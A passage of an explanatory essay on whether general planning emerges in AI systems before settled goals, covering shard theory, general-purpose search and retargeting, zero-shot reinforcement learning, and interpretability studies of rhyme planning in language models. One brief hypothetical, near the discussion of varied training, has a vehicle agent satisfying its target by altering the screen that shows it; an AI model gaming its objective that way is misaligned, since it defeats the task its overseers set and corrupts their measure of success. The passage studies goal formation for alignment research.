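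Ruthenis's claim that training would not connect a new search directly to the reward rests on this distinction. The world model may have no concept of the reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it has one, a search aimed directly at the reward would bypass skills like the one in the forest.

He considers using the search both to earn reward and to recover the hidden skills. This would work if the agent had unlimited time to recover every skill before acting, but it has to act in the meantime. There is also no gradual path to such a design. Representing the reward as a target could take many updates, and the early ones would bring no improvement because the search would contribute nothing until they were all finished.

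The conflict channel weakens the argument from lost skill. A search aimed at the reward could use the channel to register its recommendations alongside those of the heuristics and prevail only where the heuristics were weak, so the agent would lose no skill. The argument then depends on the missing path from the search to the reward, which is longer when the reward is harder to represent. If the score appears on the vehicle's dashboard, the world model probably predicts it already, and a few updates might connect the search to it. A reward for driving considerately would take much longer to represent.

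Turner also complained that Ruthenis relied too much on what selection would favour overall. Ruthenis replied that he had deliberately asked only which small change would help training from a given point.

### How heuristics and search use each other

A new search needs a target that improves performance immediately, and the heuristics can supply one because their combined effect already correlates with reward. Ruthenis thinks the format of their shared channel might be simple enough to pass problems to the search as well. In one of his examples, a heuristic that used a crude method to work out where a predator might attack from can now pass that problem to the search, along with some ideas to start from. The search returns a better answer, so the agent improves at something it was already doing.

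Meanwhile, the search begins to reconstruct what the heuristics were for. It gathers statistics on when each heuristic is active and what follows, and it can also run a heuristic on hypothetical situations to see how it responds. Ruthenis thinks it would plausibly be quicker for training to improve the search's ability to work out the heuristics than to rewrite each one in a readable form, which would take many updates per heuristic.

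The search usually recovers a heuristic's purpose in this way, not the reward that reinforced it. Training may have produced a chess heuristic because winning at chess led to reward, but the heuristic itself deals only with chess, so the search would identify its purpose as winning at chess. The recovered purposes become part of the world model. The search can then target them without waiting for the heuristics to activate, and over time it sets more of its own problems.

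Ruthenis was unsure whether every heuristic should count as containing a goal, since knowing how to fold a blanket seems to be only a skill. But an agent with a great many chess heuristics could reasonably conclude that it values winning at chess, so he decided to count blanket-folding too, as a rudimentary value too weak to have much influence. This partly settles the order of development by definition, because if every learned skill contains a small goal, any planner that develops after the skills also develops after some goals.

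### The disagreements with Turner and Foster

Turner thought the search probably comes from heuristics that control planning machinery, so heuristics would not need to take control of it in a separate step. He expected many heuristics to share one routine for grabbing, for example, instead of the network learning to grab a cup separately for juice and for milk. Similarly, he did not expect five heuristics to each work out whether the other side of the room is reachable. He guessed that shared routines like these eventually generalise into a planner.

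Turner thought the finished planner was still a set of heuristics. One might check recent memory for anything relevant to the target, and another might suggest five candidate outcomes for the shards to rank. Ruthenis agreed that the search could originate as Turner described, but he thought the finished search was "not made of heuristics". In his view, it uses heuristics, such as repeating an old plan that should work, but is itself a systematic way of drawing on the knowledge in the world model.

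The two could therefore agree about how a planner developed and still expect different behavior from it. A set of tricks that worked for earlier targets may produce poor plans for a target unlike any of them, even when the world model contains everything the planner needs. A general algorithm should do about as well on such a target as the world model and the available time allow.

Foster denied that there is a separate algorithm, and he and Ruthenis debated the example of a person who is afraid of spiders and plans to win a bet by sleeping in a haunted house. Because the person never pictures the night in detail, spiders don't come to mind and the fear doesn't affect the plan. They discover the problem when they wake up with a spider on their nose. Someone who had already concluded "I dislike spiders" could require any plan to avoid them, and would reason that an abandoned house probably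 has some. Ruthenis takes this to show that a planner can apply a value when the shard behind the fear is inactive.

Foster accepted that a person could learn to check plans for spiders. But the check only shows that a plan involves spiders, and something still has to make the person drop the plan for that reason. He thought the shard that responds when the person sees a spider also does this, triggered by the thought of one. He compared planning to the way a language model writes, with each output fed back as input to the same circuits.

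A search of the form *S*(*M*, *T*) could reject the haunted house without fear if *T* included the absence of spiders. Foster's question is then how that condition got into *T*. Ruthenis admitted that he was not entirely sure how a mature planner comes to adopt the purposes it has recovered. He also assumed, fairly strongly, that the planner is separate. He cited a theory of consciousness and the idea that goals and planning ability can vary independently, and he added that his own shards seemed less legible to him than his past thoughts. These points do not show that training produces a separate planner.

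### What successive checkpoints would show

The three positions imply different results if we test a network's checkpoints in order, both by giving the network targets and by disabling the parts it uses to plan.

| | How planning for supplied targets improves | What happens when those parts are disabled | What the same parts did at earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruthenis** | In many areas at around the same time, as far as the world model allows | Planning gets worse for every target, while familiar habits mostly survive | Uncertain, since he leaves the origin of the search open |
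| **Turner** | It spreads as more heuristics come to share the same routines | Planning gets worse for many targets, and so do the habits that use those routines | They carried out narrower tasks for particular heuristics |
| **Foster** | Unevenly, in one area after another, following experience in each | The damage varies by area and affects ordinary skills as well as planning | They were ordinary learned responses, and there was no separate planner |

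How quickly planning improves would be weak evidence by itself. Ruthenis expects training to give the search more capacity gradually, so its effects could appear gradually. On Turner's account, planning could improve suddenly if the network learned one missing routine that let several existing ones work together. Disabling parts of the network would be more informative, particularly if this broke planning everywhere but left habits intact, a result that Foster's view makes unlikely.

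All three predict that some motivation develops before general planning. Early checkpoints should tend towards particular outcomes in particular situations before the network can plan for a wide range of supplied targets. A network that could plan for many targets but had no such tendencies would be evidence against all three.

### Whether this model has a goal-free stage

In Ruthenis's model, the heuristics start using the search algorithm almost as soon as it forms, so there is no period when a capable planner goes unused. There could still be a stage without goals, because the heuristics may use the planner for purposes too narrow to count as goals.

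Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who, as a child, comes to like expensive cars and silk pillows. Later the man concludes that he values anything that signifies high status, and he would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Ruthenis calls this merging of particular likes into a general value "value compilation". If the man could already plan for almost any target while his preferences were still limited to particular luxuries, he passed through a goal-free stage that ended when he began to pursue status in general.

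Whether an AI develops a general search before it has a goal depends on what its heuristics favour. If an AI navigating a town is always rewarded for reaching the harbour, its heuristics may already favour the harbour from everywhere in town, so it has a goal before its search is general. If the rewards vary widely, the heuristics may favour many unrelated outcomes, and the search could become general before any of those outcomes becomes a goal.

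The length of the stage depends on how quickly the purposes merge. A reader suggested that heuristics with access to the search might perform so well that training would put no pressure on the system to make their purposes explicit, leaving it much as shard theory describes. Ruthenis replied that this could happen if all the training took place in one kind of environment. A person who learns the norms of one society can follow them without asking what they are for, but someone who keeps moving between societies has to work out the purpose of norms to adapt. Varied training would therefore encourage general search but also shorten the goal-free stage. He also accepted that merging can stop partway, as when people refuse to abandon a moral rule for an abstract argument about the greater good.

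Tests on checkpoints could miss the end of the stage. In Ruthenis's model, the search merges the purposes while the system is running, and no weights have to change. A checkpoint that shows only scattered preferences in short tests might still arrive at a broad goal if it had longer to think, so an experimenter would have to run each copy for long enough to find out. The timing of Ruthenis's surgery therefore depends on both how much training the system has had and how much thinking it has done since the search formed.

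Ruthenis later made an argument that leaves less room for a goal-free stage. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) is his case for expecting agents with a general problem-solver aimed at one fixed goal. In the discussion below the post, he argued that sufficiently varied environments force an agent to generate new heuristics as it acts. Training would build the generator only if the new heuristics served the reward, so the generator would be aimed at least roughly at the reward from the start. It would also need to rank above the existing heuristics so that it could suppress any that stopped working.

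One critic asked why the shards could not call the generator as a temporary routine, store the heuristics it produced and carry on as before. The critic drew a comparison with evolution, which might have favoured a mutation that made all human planning serve the spread of a person's genes. Such a mutation was probably not available to evolution, and people have planning machinery that accepts many different goals. Ruthenis answered that a generator whose products served something other than the reward would waste resources, so training would remove it or aim it closer to the reward. But this shows only that the generator's products must be useful each time it is called. The shards could ensure that by supplying a different target each time, which is also how *Value Formation* describes the search's first uses.

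## Why planning might become general before any goal is fixed

In shard theory and in Ruthenis's model, a planner gets its first targets from heuristics that already favour some outcomes. Wentworth instead bases his case for general-purpose search on the problems a system has to solve. In *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, he argues that hard problems break into many different smaller ones. He expects training to produce one method for solving all of them, because one general method takes up less of the network than many specialised ones.

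Wentworth's main example is a colleague who did many varied jobs, most of them only once, and still did them decently, so the colleague can't have learned a set of shortcuts for each. But efficient planning needs shortcuts because there are far too many possible plans to try them all, and a shortcut for finding a shop doesn't help calm an online argument. Wentworth suggests that a planner may have general methods for making new shortcuts, and that many shortcuts may depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal.

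### How A* search gets its shortcuts

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network of places. For each place *n* that it has reached, it calculates

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It then extends the route from the place with the lowest total. Suppose it has reached two junctions in a maze. One is 6 metres from the entrance and an estimated 5 from the exit, which makes 11. The other is 4 metres from the entrance and an estimated 8 from the exit, which makes 12, so A* continues from the first. Without any estimate it would continue from the second, and it would go on to explore in every direction. Computer scientists call *h* a heuristic, but it only guides a search, whereas the heuristics in shard theory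 choose actions.

The estimate can come from relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints and solving what is left. Wentworth's example is to ignore the walls of the maze, so that the shortest path is a straight line. If the exit is 3 metres east and 4 metres north, the estimate is 5 metres. Putting the walls back can't shorten the route, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest route. The same formula gives a new estimate if the exit moves, so nothing has to be learned about any particular exit.

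Wentworth expects many shortcuts to carry over from one goal to another because an environment's constraints stay the same when the goal changes. Physical laws, prices and the length of the day limit every plan, and the same few limits tend to matter most. A person with a crowded calendar can start by looking for a free slot whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Someone with the same goals but plenty of free time would gain less from doing so.

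One commenter, Leon Lang, doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction. In a maze, the walls are obviously the constraint to ignore, but most problems don't come divided into constraints. Dividing them is a substantial skill, and Wentworth's argument doesn't explain how training would teach it.

### Shah's objections and the Stockfish example

Shah argued with Wentworth about this in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He pointed out that a system limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it proposes. If a vehicle's planner proposes only routes that end at the harbour and is then given a new destination to judge them by, it will choose the harbour route that passes closest to that destination.

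Wentworth thought Shah was treating all search as guessing and then checking, and brought up A*, which guides its search with an estimate of the remaining distance to the target. Shah replied that he had A* in mind too. He said that retargeting it would mean changing the estimate as well as the target, and he expected the estimates in a powerful AI to be far more specialised than today's. Wentworth responded with the example of the maze, where the new estimate is produced automatically.

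A search can use estimates made for one goal or estimates that work for any goal. Suppose a town has 1,000 road junctions, and a vehicle stores the exact driving distance from each one to the harbour. At every junction it would take the road that gives the shortest remaining trip, and it would never explore a dead end. Straight-line distance works for any destination, but it is only a rough guide. The stored distances are better for a vehicle that only drives to the harbour. Shah asked why training would not fill a search that has one goal with shortcuts like these.

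Wentworth answered that the search is recursive. It calls itself on sub-problems, so it would have many targets even if the "outermost call" always had the same one. Stored distances to Seattle, for example, don't help much in finding a route to Sacramento. Shah conceded that his objection did not clearly apply to such a system and said that recursion was the main thing he had not been thinking about, but he still doubted that real systems would rely much on search.

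The commenter who brought up Stockfish made a stronger claim, that the best methods for a fixed amount of computation are almost never retargetable. The commenter argued that specialised shortcuts multiply a system's speed, so general methods can't compete, and gave sorting as an example. Shuffling ten items at random until they are in order takes 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes about 24 comparisons.

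This example fits Wentworth's view better. Quicksort is fast because it is specialised for sorting, but it will sort by price, date or surname if someone supplies the rule for comparing two items. Only some parts of Stockfish depend on the aim of winning. The share of a network's parts that depend on its goal determines how much of its skill would survive retargeting, and neither side had measured that share.

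Others in the thread accepted that specialised methods do better on most individual tasks, but replied that a system made only of such methods would not be generally intelligent. The commenter answered that even general minds are much better at pursuing some goals than others. People, for example, find it much easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron, though they could do either. A retargeted AI might likewise pursue its new goal, but much less well than rivals trained for theirs.

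### What variety can and cannot decide

Wentworth's recursion argument better supports the claim that a system's search is separable from its goal than the claim that general search develops before any goal. An AI driver that is always rewarded for reaching the harbour may also have to find fuel, buy a ferry ticket and get round roadblocks. A search that solves all these problems can take many targets, but they are all steps towards a final target that has been the same since training began. For general planning to come before any goal, the final target has to vary too.

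If the destination never changes during training, a general planner given the harbour as its goal and a planner that can only aim for the harbour take the same actions and earn the same reward. Which one develops therefore depends on how much storage and computation each needs and on which kinds of solution are easier for the network to learn. In the example town, storing the distances to the harbour takes 1,000 numbers, while a map takes at least 2,000, plus a search routine. Wentworth relies on training to favour compact solutions, but with a single destination and fixed roads, the compact solution is to store the distances and not plan at all. If the roads change every day, the stored distances become useless and the vehicle has to plan, though it may still be able to plan only for the harbour.

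Suppose a screen shows one of fifty addresses on each trip, all equally often. A planner that can only aim for the harbour succeeds on 2% of trips, and a general planner succeeds on all of them. Fifty sets of stored distances would also succeed, but they would take 50,000 numbers, and a set for every junction in town would take a million. The map stays the same size however many targets there are, and only the map helps with an address that never came up in training. Varied targets therefore rule out a planner with one built-in target immediately, but they rule out a collection of special-purpose routines only when there are too many targets to store.

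Researchers also disagree about whether networks favour compact solutions. Wentworth argued that a solution using fewer of a network's weights leaves more of them free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for internal search, accepted that general methods for making shortcuts were a strong reason to expect something like A*, but he rejected the argument from compactness. He said the usual explanation for a preference for compact solutions is that training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs. He also argued that if networks were full of free weights, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they had managed a factor of about two before performance dropped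 sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two might already mean a great many free weights, and that he had some mathematics suggesting the two kinds of simplicity were related.

Vendrov also thought that recursion would favour search only in networks that feed their results back into themselves. Transformers, the design behind most language models, do not feed results back within a single pass, although a model can write out an intermediate result and read it in a later pass.

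One objection to Turner's diamond training is that it would never teach a robot to think, partly because a robot with only diamonds at stake has little use for a planner that could pursue anything else. Turner replied that his tasks included chess games and mazes, and that a network that had imitated people would start with capable subroutines. He suggested that reward might only have to rearrange these subroutines and change how much weight each one gets. He compared this to the finding that experts are good at spotting which facts matter but often do worse than a simple formula at combining them. If he is right, the robot gets much of its planning ability from imitation, before it develops an interest in diamonds.

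The critic's worry that harder tasks would promote goals of their own applies to varied training in general. Some habits, such as keeping the tank full, help on every trip, so reward strengthens them every time. A vehicle that never sees the same address twice might still acquire a lasting preference for a full tank. It might also acquire the goal of making its location match the address on the screen, which it could achieve by changing the screen. Varied targets can therefore stop any one destination from becoming a goal but still leave the system with a goal that all its tasks have in common.

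### Systems that learn before anyone chooses their target

Engineers can deliberately train a system on varied targets. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a network receives a target as an input, along with its view of the current situation. Researchers call these targets goals, although they come from outside the system.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm one difficult target per task, such as a box with its lid neatly on top, and no reward. One network learned from the arm's recorded movements which states tend to follow which actions. A second network, the policy, learned to choose actions that lead to a requested state. Random movement never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of the arm tasks. The trained arm first put the lid on after 3,197 attempts on average, and first got a peg into a hole after 15,895. Long before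 then, it had learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. Some of its behavior looked more like play, such as punching the lid until it flipped over.

The arm always tried to reach the same target during data collection, but the algorithm trained the policy on many targets. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the target they cared about, it did worse. They have no theory of why the method works so well. Still, they wanted a single outcome, and training on other targets helped the policy reach it, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument.

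Zero-shot reinforcement learning postpones the choice of target altogether. A system explores an environment without any reward, as a rat might explore a maze before there is food in it, and must later act well for a reward function it has never met, with no further training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces one of the main methods, forward-backward representations, to work by Touati and Ollivier in 2021. The method starts from a quantity called the successor measure:

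*M*(*X* | *s*, *a*) = Σ γ^*t* · Pr(*s*ₜ is in *X*)

This adds up, over all future steps *t*, the probability that the system will be in some set of states *X* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a given policy. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Suppose turning left gives an expected 4 steps at the harbour and 1 at the church, and turning right gives 1 and 3. If each step at the harbour earns one point and the church earns nothing, left is worth 4 and right is worth 1. If each step at the church also earns three points, left is worth 7 and right is worth 10. The same predictions work for both rewards, so the system can learn them before either reward is specified.

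But the predictions depend on the policy, and a different reward requires a different policy. Forward-backward methods therefore learn a family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers *z*. They approximate the successor measure by multiplying two learned functions, *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) for where the system is now and *B*(*s*′) for where it might end up. During training, the algorithm draws *z* at random and trains the corresponding policy to choose actions for which *F* · *z* is high. Once a reward is given, the system computes *z* by averaging reward times *B* over a sample of stored states. To reach a particular state, it uses the value of *B* for that state as *z*.

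*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to control a real humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. After training in simulation, the robot could hold a requested pose, copy a recorded movement or pursue a new reward without retraining. The method lost some performance under realistic conditions. In simulation, an idealised version with full information and unvarying physics averaged 299.3 on the reward tasks. The version fit for a real robot averaged 221.9 when the physics varied and 207.3 in a different simulator. In that simulator, its average error in reaching poses was 1.10 for poses from the training recordings and 1.47 for poses from another collection.

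Li and colleagues trained this robot without giving it a task, but it still acquired preferences. They added one term that rewards movement resembling recorded human motion and another that penalises unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Both terms apply to every value of *z*. The robot accepts almost any pose as a target and prefers to move like a person whichever one it is given. These preferences were deliberate, and the basic method works without them.

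Prediction may supply much of what these systems need. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) replaces complicated estimates of successor measures with a simpler task, predicting the network's own internal description of the next state. This fails on its own because the descriptions of different states become too alike, but the results are competitive when a correction keeps them distinct. The wider approach still has weaknesses. According to the survey, forward-backward methods depend on good exploration, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that biased estimates of value can reduce a policy to imitating its data.

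### Whether these systems search

A system that can reach many targets must contain a good deal of information about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this for environments that are finite and fully visible, whose rules do not change and in which every state is reachable from every other. Their agents take targets made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out an estimate of *P* that is wrong by at most

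√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 when *n* is 11 and about 0.07 when *n* is 101. The method offers the agent either-or tasks. If a maintenance robot can either mend a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which it is more likely to do successfully, and enough of these choices make it possible to estimate the probabilities closely. No such method can work for an agent that deals only with the immediate result of its next action.

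Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some targets, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe and shows that targets built from two different sub-goals are enough.

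Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. The theorem applies to any agent with the required success rate, however it works inside. A huge table listing the best action for every target in every state would qualify, even though it does no planning.

Zero-shot systems are closer to the table than to A*. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) defines the problem as one where the agent must return a policy "with no further planning or learning". A single network produces all of the humanoid's policies, so they are not stored one by one, but the humanoid still does not compare possible futures before it moves, because that work was done during training. Choosing *z* for a new reward takes one averaging formula, much like the line-fitting formula that Sourbut did not want to call search.

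Closing a road after training would test the difference. A vehicle that consults a map would find a way round once the map showed the closure. A forward-backward policy would have learned its predictions with the road open, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines this type of system as one trained for a fixed environment. Li and colleagues add search, but only after training and only in simulation. When the robot can't reach a pose at first, a program tries many values of *z*, keeps the best and tries new values near them.

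The humanoid comes close to having a general-purpose search over poses and movements by Wentworth's definition, which doesn't specify how the search works internally. It also has a place where people can change the target without damaging the skill, which retargeting requires. Under the stricter definition of planning as working out consequences before acting, the humanoid shows only that general competence can come before a goal. That competence could support planning if a search used its predictions, but here people had to supply the search.

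These systems show that a network can become good at reaching many targets before it wants any particular one. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training by reward, because their designers gave each network an input for the target and trained it on thousands of different targets. A network trained on a single reward has no such input and would have to develop an equivalent itself. Language-model pretraining is a closer test, because the variety comes from the text and engineers don't provide a separate input for the target.

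## Language-model pretraining as a stage before goals

Pretraining teaches a network to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant through instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, and through reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the network gets no reward for bringing about outcomes. If it learns to plan at that stage, it can plan before reward has built any shards, and the most widely used kind of AI does not develop in the order shard theory predicts.

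### How predicting text could teach planning

Suppose engineers train a network on the logbooks of thousands of drivers in the harbour town. Each logbook lists the turns of one trip, and the network learns to predict the next turn. One logbook begins with a note that the road past the church is closed. Its driver has been heading for the harbour and now takes a side street. A network that has learned only which way drivers usually turn there might give the side street a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. Another network might infer from the earlier turns that the driver wants to reach the harbour, compute which open roads lead there, and give the side street a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.2. Training favours the second method, although the network has never driven and receives no reward when the driver arrives.

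Many texts resemble these logbooks. In the record of a chess game, a mathematical proof or a story about a burglary, what comes next depends on what someone wants and how they expect to get it. A network can predict such texts with a search of the form *S*(*M*, *T*), where *T* is its best guess at the person's target. The targets vary greatly from text to text, and by Wentworth's argument this variety favours one general method over many stored routines.

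The planner would also affect the model's behaviour without any further training. A language model writes by picking words using the same probabilities it learned for predicting text written by people, so anything that improves its predictions changes what it writes.

Learning to predict text may still train planning only weakly. During pretraining, the network always predicts from the true text so far, which is called teacher forcing. If it gets a turn in a driver's route wrong, its next prediction still starts from where the driver really went, so it never has to recover from a mistake. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give this as one reason why models might learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss. They suggest that reinforcement learning could put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model then has to continue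 from its own earlier choices.

### Turner's allowance in the diamond story

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner allowed that prediction and imitation might teach the robot to plan before its diamond shard forms. Given this, shard theorists can still argue that reward builds a modern AI system's goals and that a new shard uses whatever planning ability is available. But they can no longer rule out a checkpoint that plans well and has no settled goal, because the argument from credit assignment covers only training by reward.

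A shard theorist could answer that the robot's planning never lacked motivation, because imitation copied human shards along with the planning that developed around them. The robot imitated people who wanted diamonds, so it already approaches diamonds some of the time when training by reward begins, which gives the trainers something to reinforce.

Even so, a copied motive is not yet the robot's own goal. It influences the robot when the situation resembles one in which a person had that motive, and the data also includes people who wanted other things. Turner also notes that nothing the network computes during pretraining changes the data it sees later. He therefore expects the network to start modelling the effects of its own decisions only once it acts and keeps learning from the results. Until then, it may be good at working out the consequences of people's actions without treating any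 action as its own.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model that had been through post-training. They trained a replacement for part of the network that was easier to interpret, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the features' activity in the original model.

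The model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

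They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It often changed the rest of the line to fit that word. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" led the model to write about stories that make "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit".

This is retargeting on a very small scale. The researchers replaced a target at one place in the network, and the model produced different words that led to the new target. But the target lasts for only one line, and the model may not always work this way. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they warn that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

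Because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, the experiment does not show when the model acquired this ability. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including every available base version. They calculated the difference between a model's average activity at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and at the end of lines rhyming with "sick". Adding 1.5 times this difference to the model's activity at a single word steered the next line toward the other rhyme. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original.

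Maar and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, a model that had planned for "trick" should end the line with that sound more often than chance. All the models did, including base models, although larger models and instruction-tuned ones generally scored higher. Pretraining therefore seems enough for some planning of this kind, and post-training strengthens it.

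Maar and colleagues' steering results may not show planning in most of the models. These models responded strongly only when the researchers changed activity at the last word of the first line, which may simply change the sound the model has to match. Steering at the line break gives better evidence of a plan, because the model has already processed the rhyming word by then. It had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but it worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each.

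Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed that this kind of planning is unusual. They trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and the probes did better on larger models in all three families tested. But when the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme substantially, in 63% of completions at the most effective layer. The other models, including one with 70 billion weights, still relied on the last word of the first line. A network can therefore contain information about a future word without that information guiding what it writes.

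### A skill learned piece by piece

Under Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard, a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare a suitable context for it. They studied instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and started with very short plans. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to represent "accountant" internally before it can choose "an" over "a".

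The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and it did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off its features for the upcoming noun. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed, but they improved greatly when the researchers made those features five times as active. On a similar task about counting animals, smaller models could work out the answer but failed to plan for it, writing that there "are 1 dog".

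In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymes about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, which seems to conflict with the finding that every model writes toward its rhyme. Both results may hold if most of the preparation happens in the last few words, since Hanna and Ameisen did find a few rare features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". When they used these features to steer the largest model in ordinary prose, only 10% of its outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to fit.

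Hanna and Ameisen also compared base and instruction-tuned versions. Base models with at least 1.7 billion weights were somewhat better at choosing "an", but only the instruction-tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably when one animal was left. They think this reflects the training data, because the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

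They conclude that these models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, learning the common and useful cases first. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry a planned rhyme contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. These findings are closer to what Foster expects than to Ruthenis's single search algorithm. But choosing a word a few steps ahead is modest planning, and a general method may be easier to find when a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back.

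### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Developers often train models to reason in writing by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) distinguishes two interpretations of the resulting gains. Sharpening means that reward raises the probability of good reasoning the base model could already produce, while discovery means that the model acquires something new. If sharpening explains most of the gains, a base model already has much of its planning ability before this training.

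Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 3.5% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model averages about 96%, because it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model averages only about 50%, because it never solves B.

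Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on every benchmark they used. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained directly with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Training on a stronger model's output, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

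One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that reinforcement learning helps at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand each model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it solved. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. Lucky guessing is therefore unlikely to explain those results, but the sample is small. They saw the same reversal in programming, where guessing hardly ever works, but the models they started from in those tests had already been trained further after pretraining.

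The answer may depend on what the base model has learned. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) agrees that current methods mainly preserve the range of solutions a base model can reach, but notes the argument that this holds only in areas where pretraining was thorough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports that argument with an experiment on models whose entire training the researchers controlled. With 128 attempts, reinforcement learning added more than 22 percentage points on the hardest problems when pretraining had included some moderately hard ones, but little when pretraining had covered them well.

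*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, using chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen examples of two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts, while models that had learned every individual step but had seen no chains did not improve at all. Feeding one result into the next step is close to what a planner does, so the finding suggests that the beginnings of planning must come from something other than reward. The researchers acknowledge that another group found reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the broader question as debated.

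Developers also blur the boundary between the stages through mid-training, in which they continue pretraining on selected material before reinforcement learning begins. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses this practice and cites an experiment in which a model that had stalled under reinforcement learning was able to keep improving when it was first trained on extra text rich in certain reasoning behaviours. The model gained the missing ability by learning to predict that text, and reinforcement learning then built on it.

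These results suggest that some ability to plan develops before training with reward, which then makes that ability more reliable and sometimes extends it. A goal-free stage could therefore exist, but the model's plans would often fail at that stage. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the ability by the standard of pass@*k*, but it would usually produce a bad plan if given that problem. The experiments don't show whether the base models had goals, because every problem supplied a target.

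### Goals, characters and defaults

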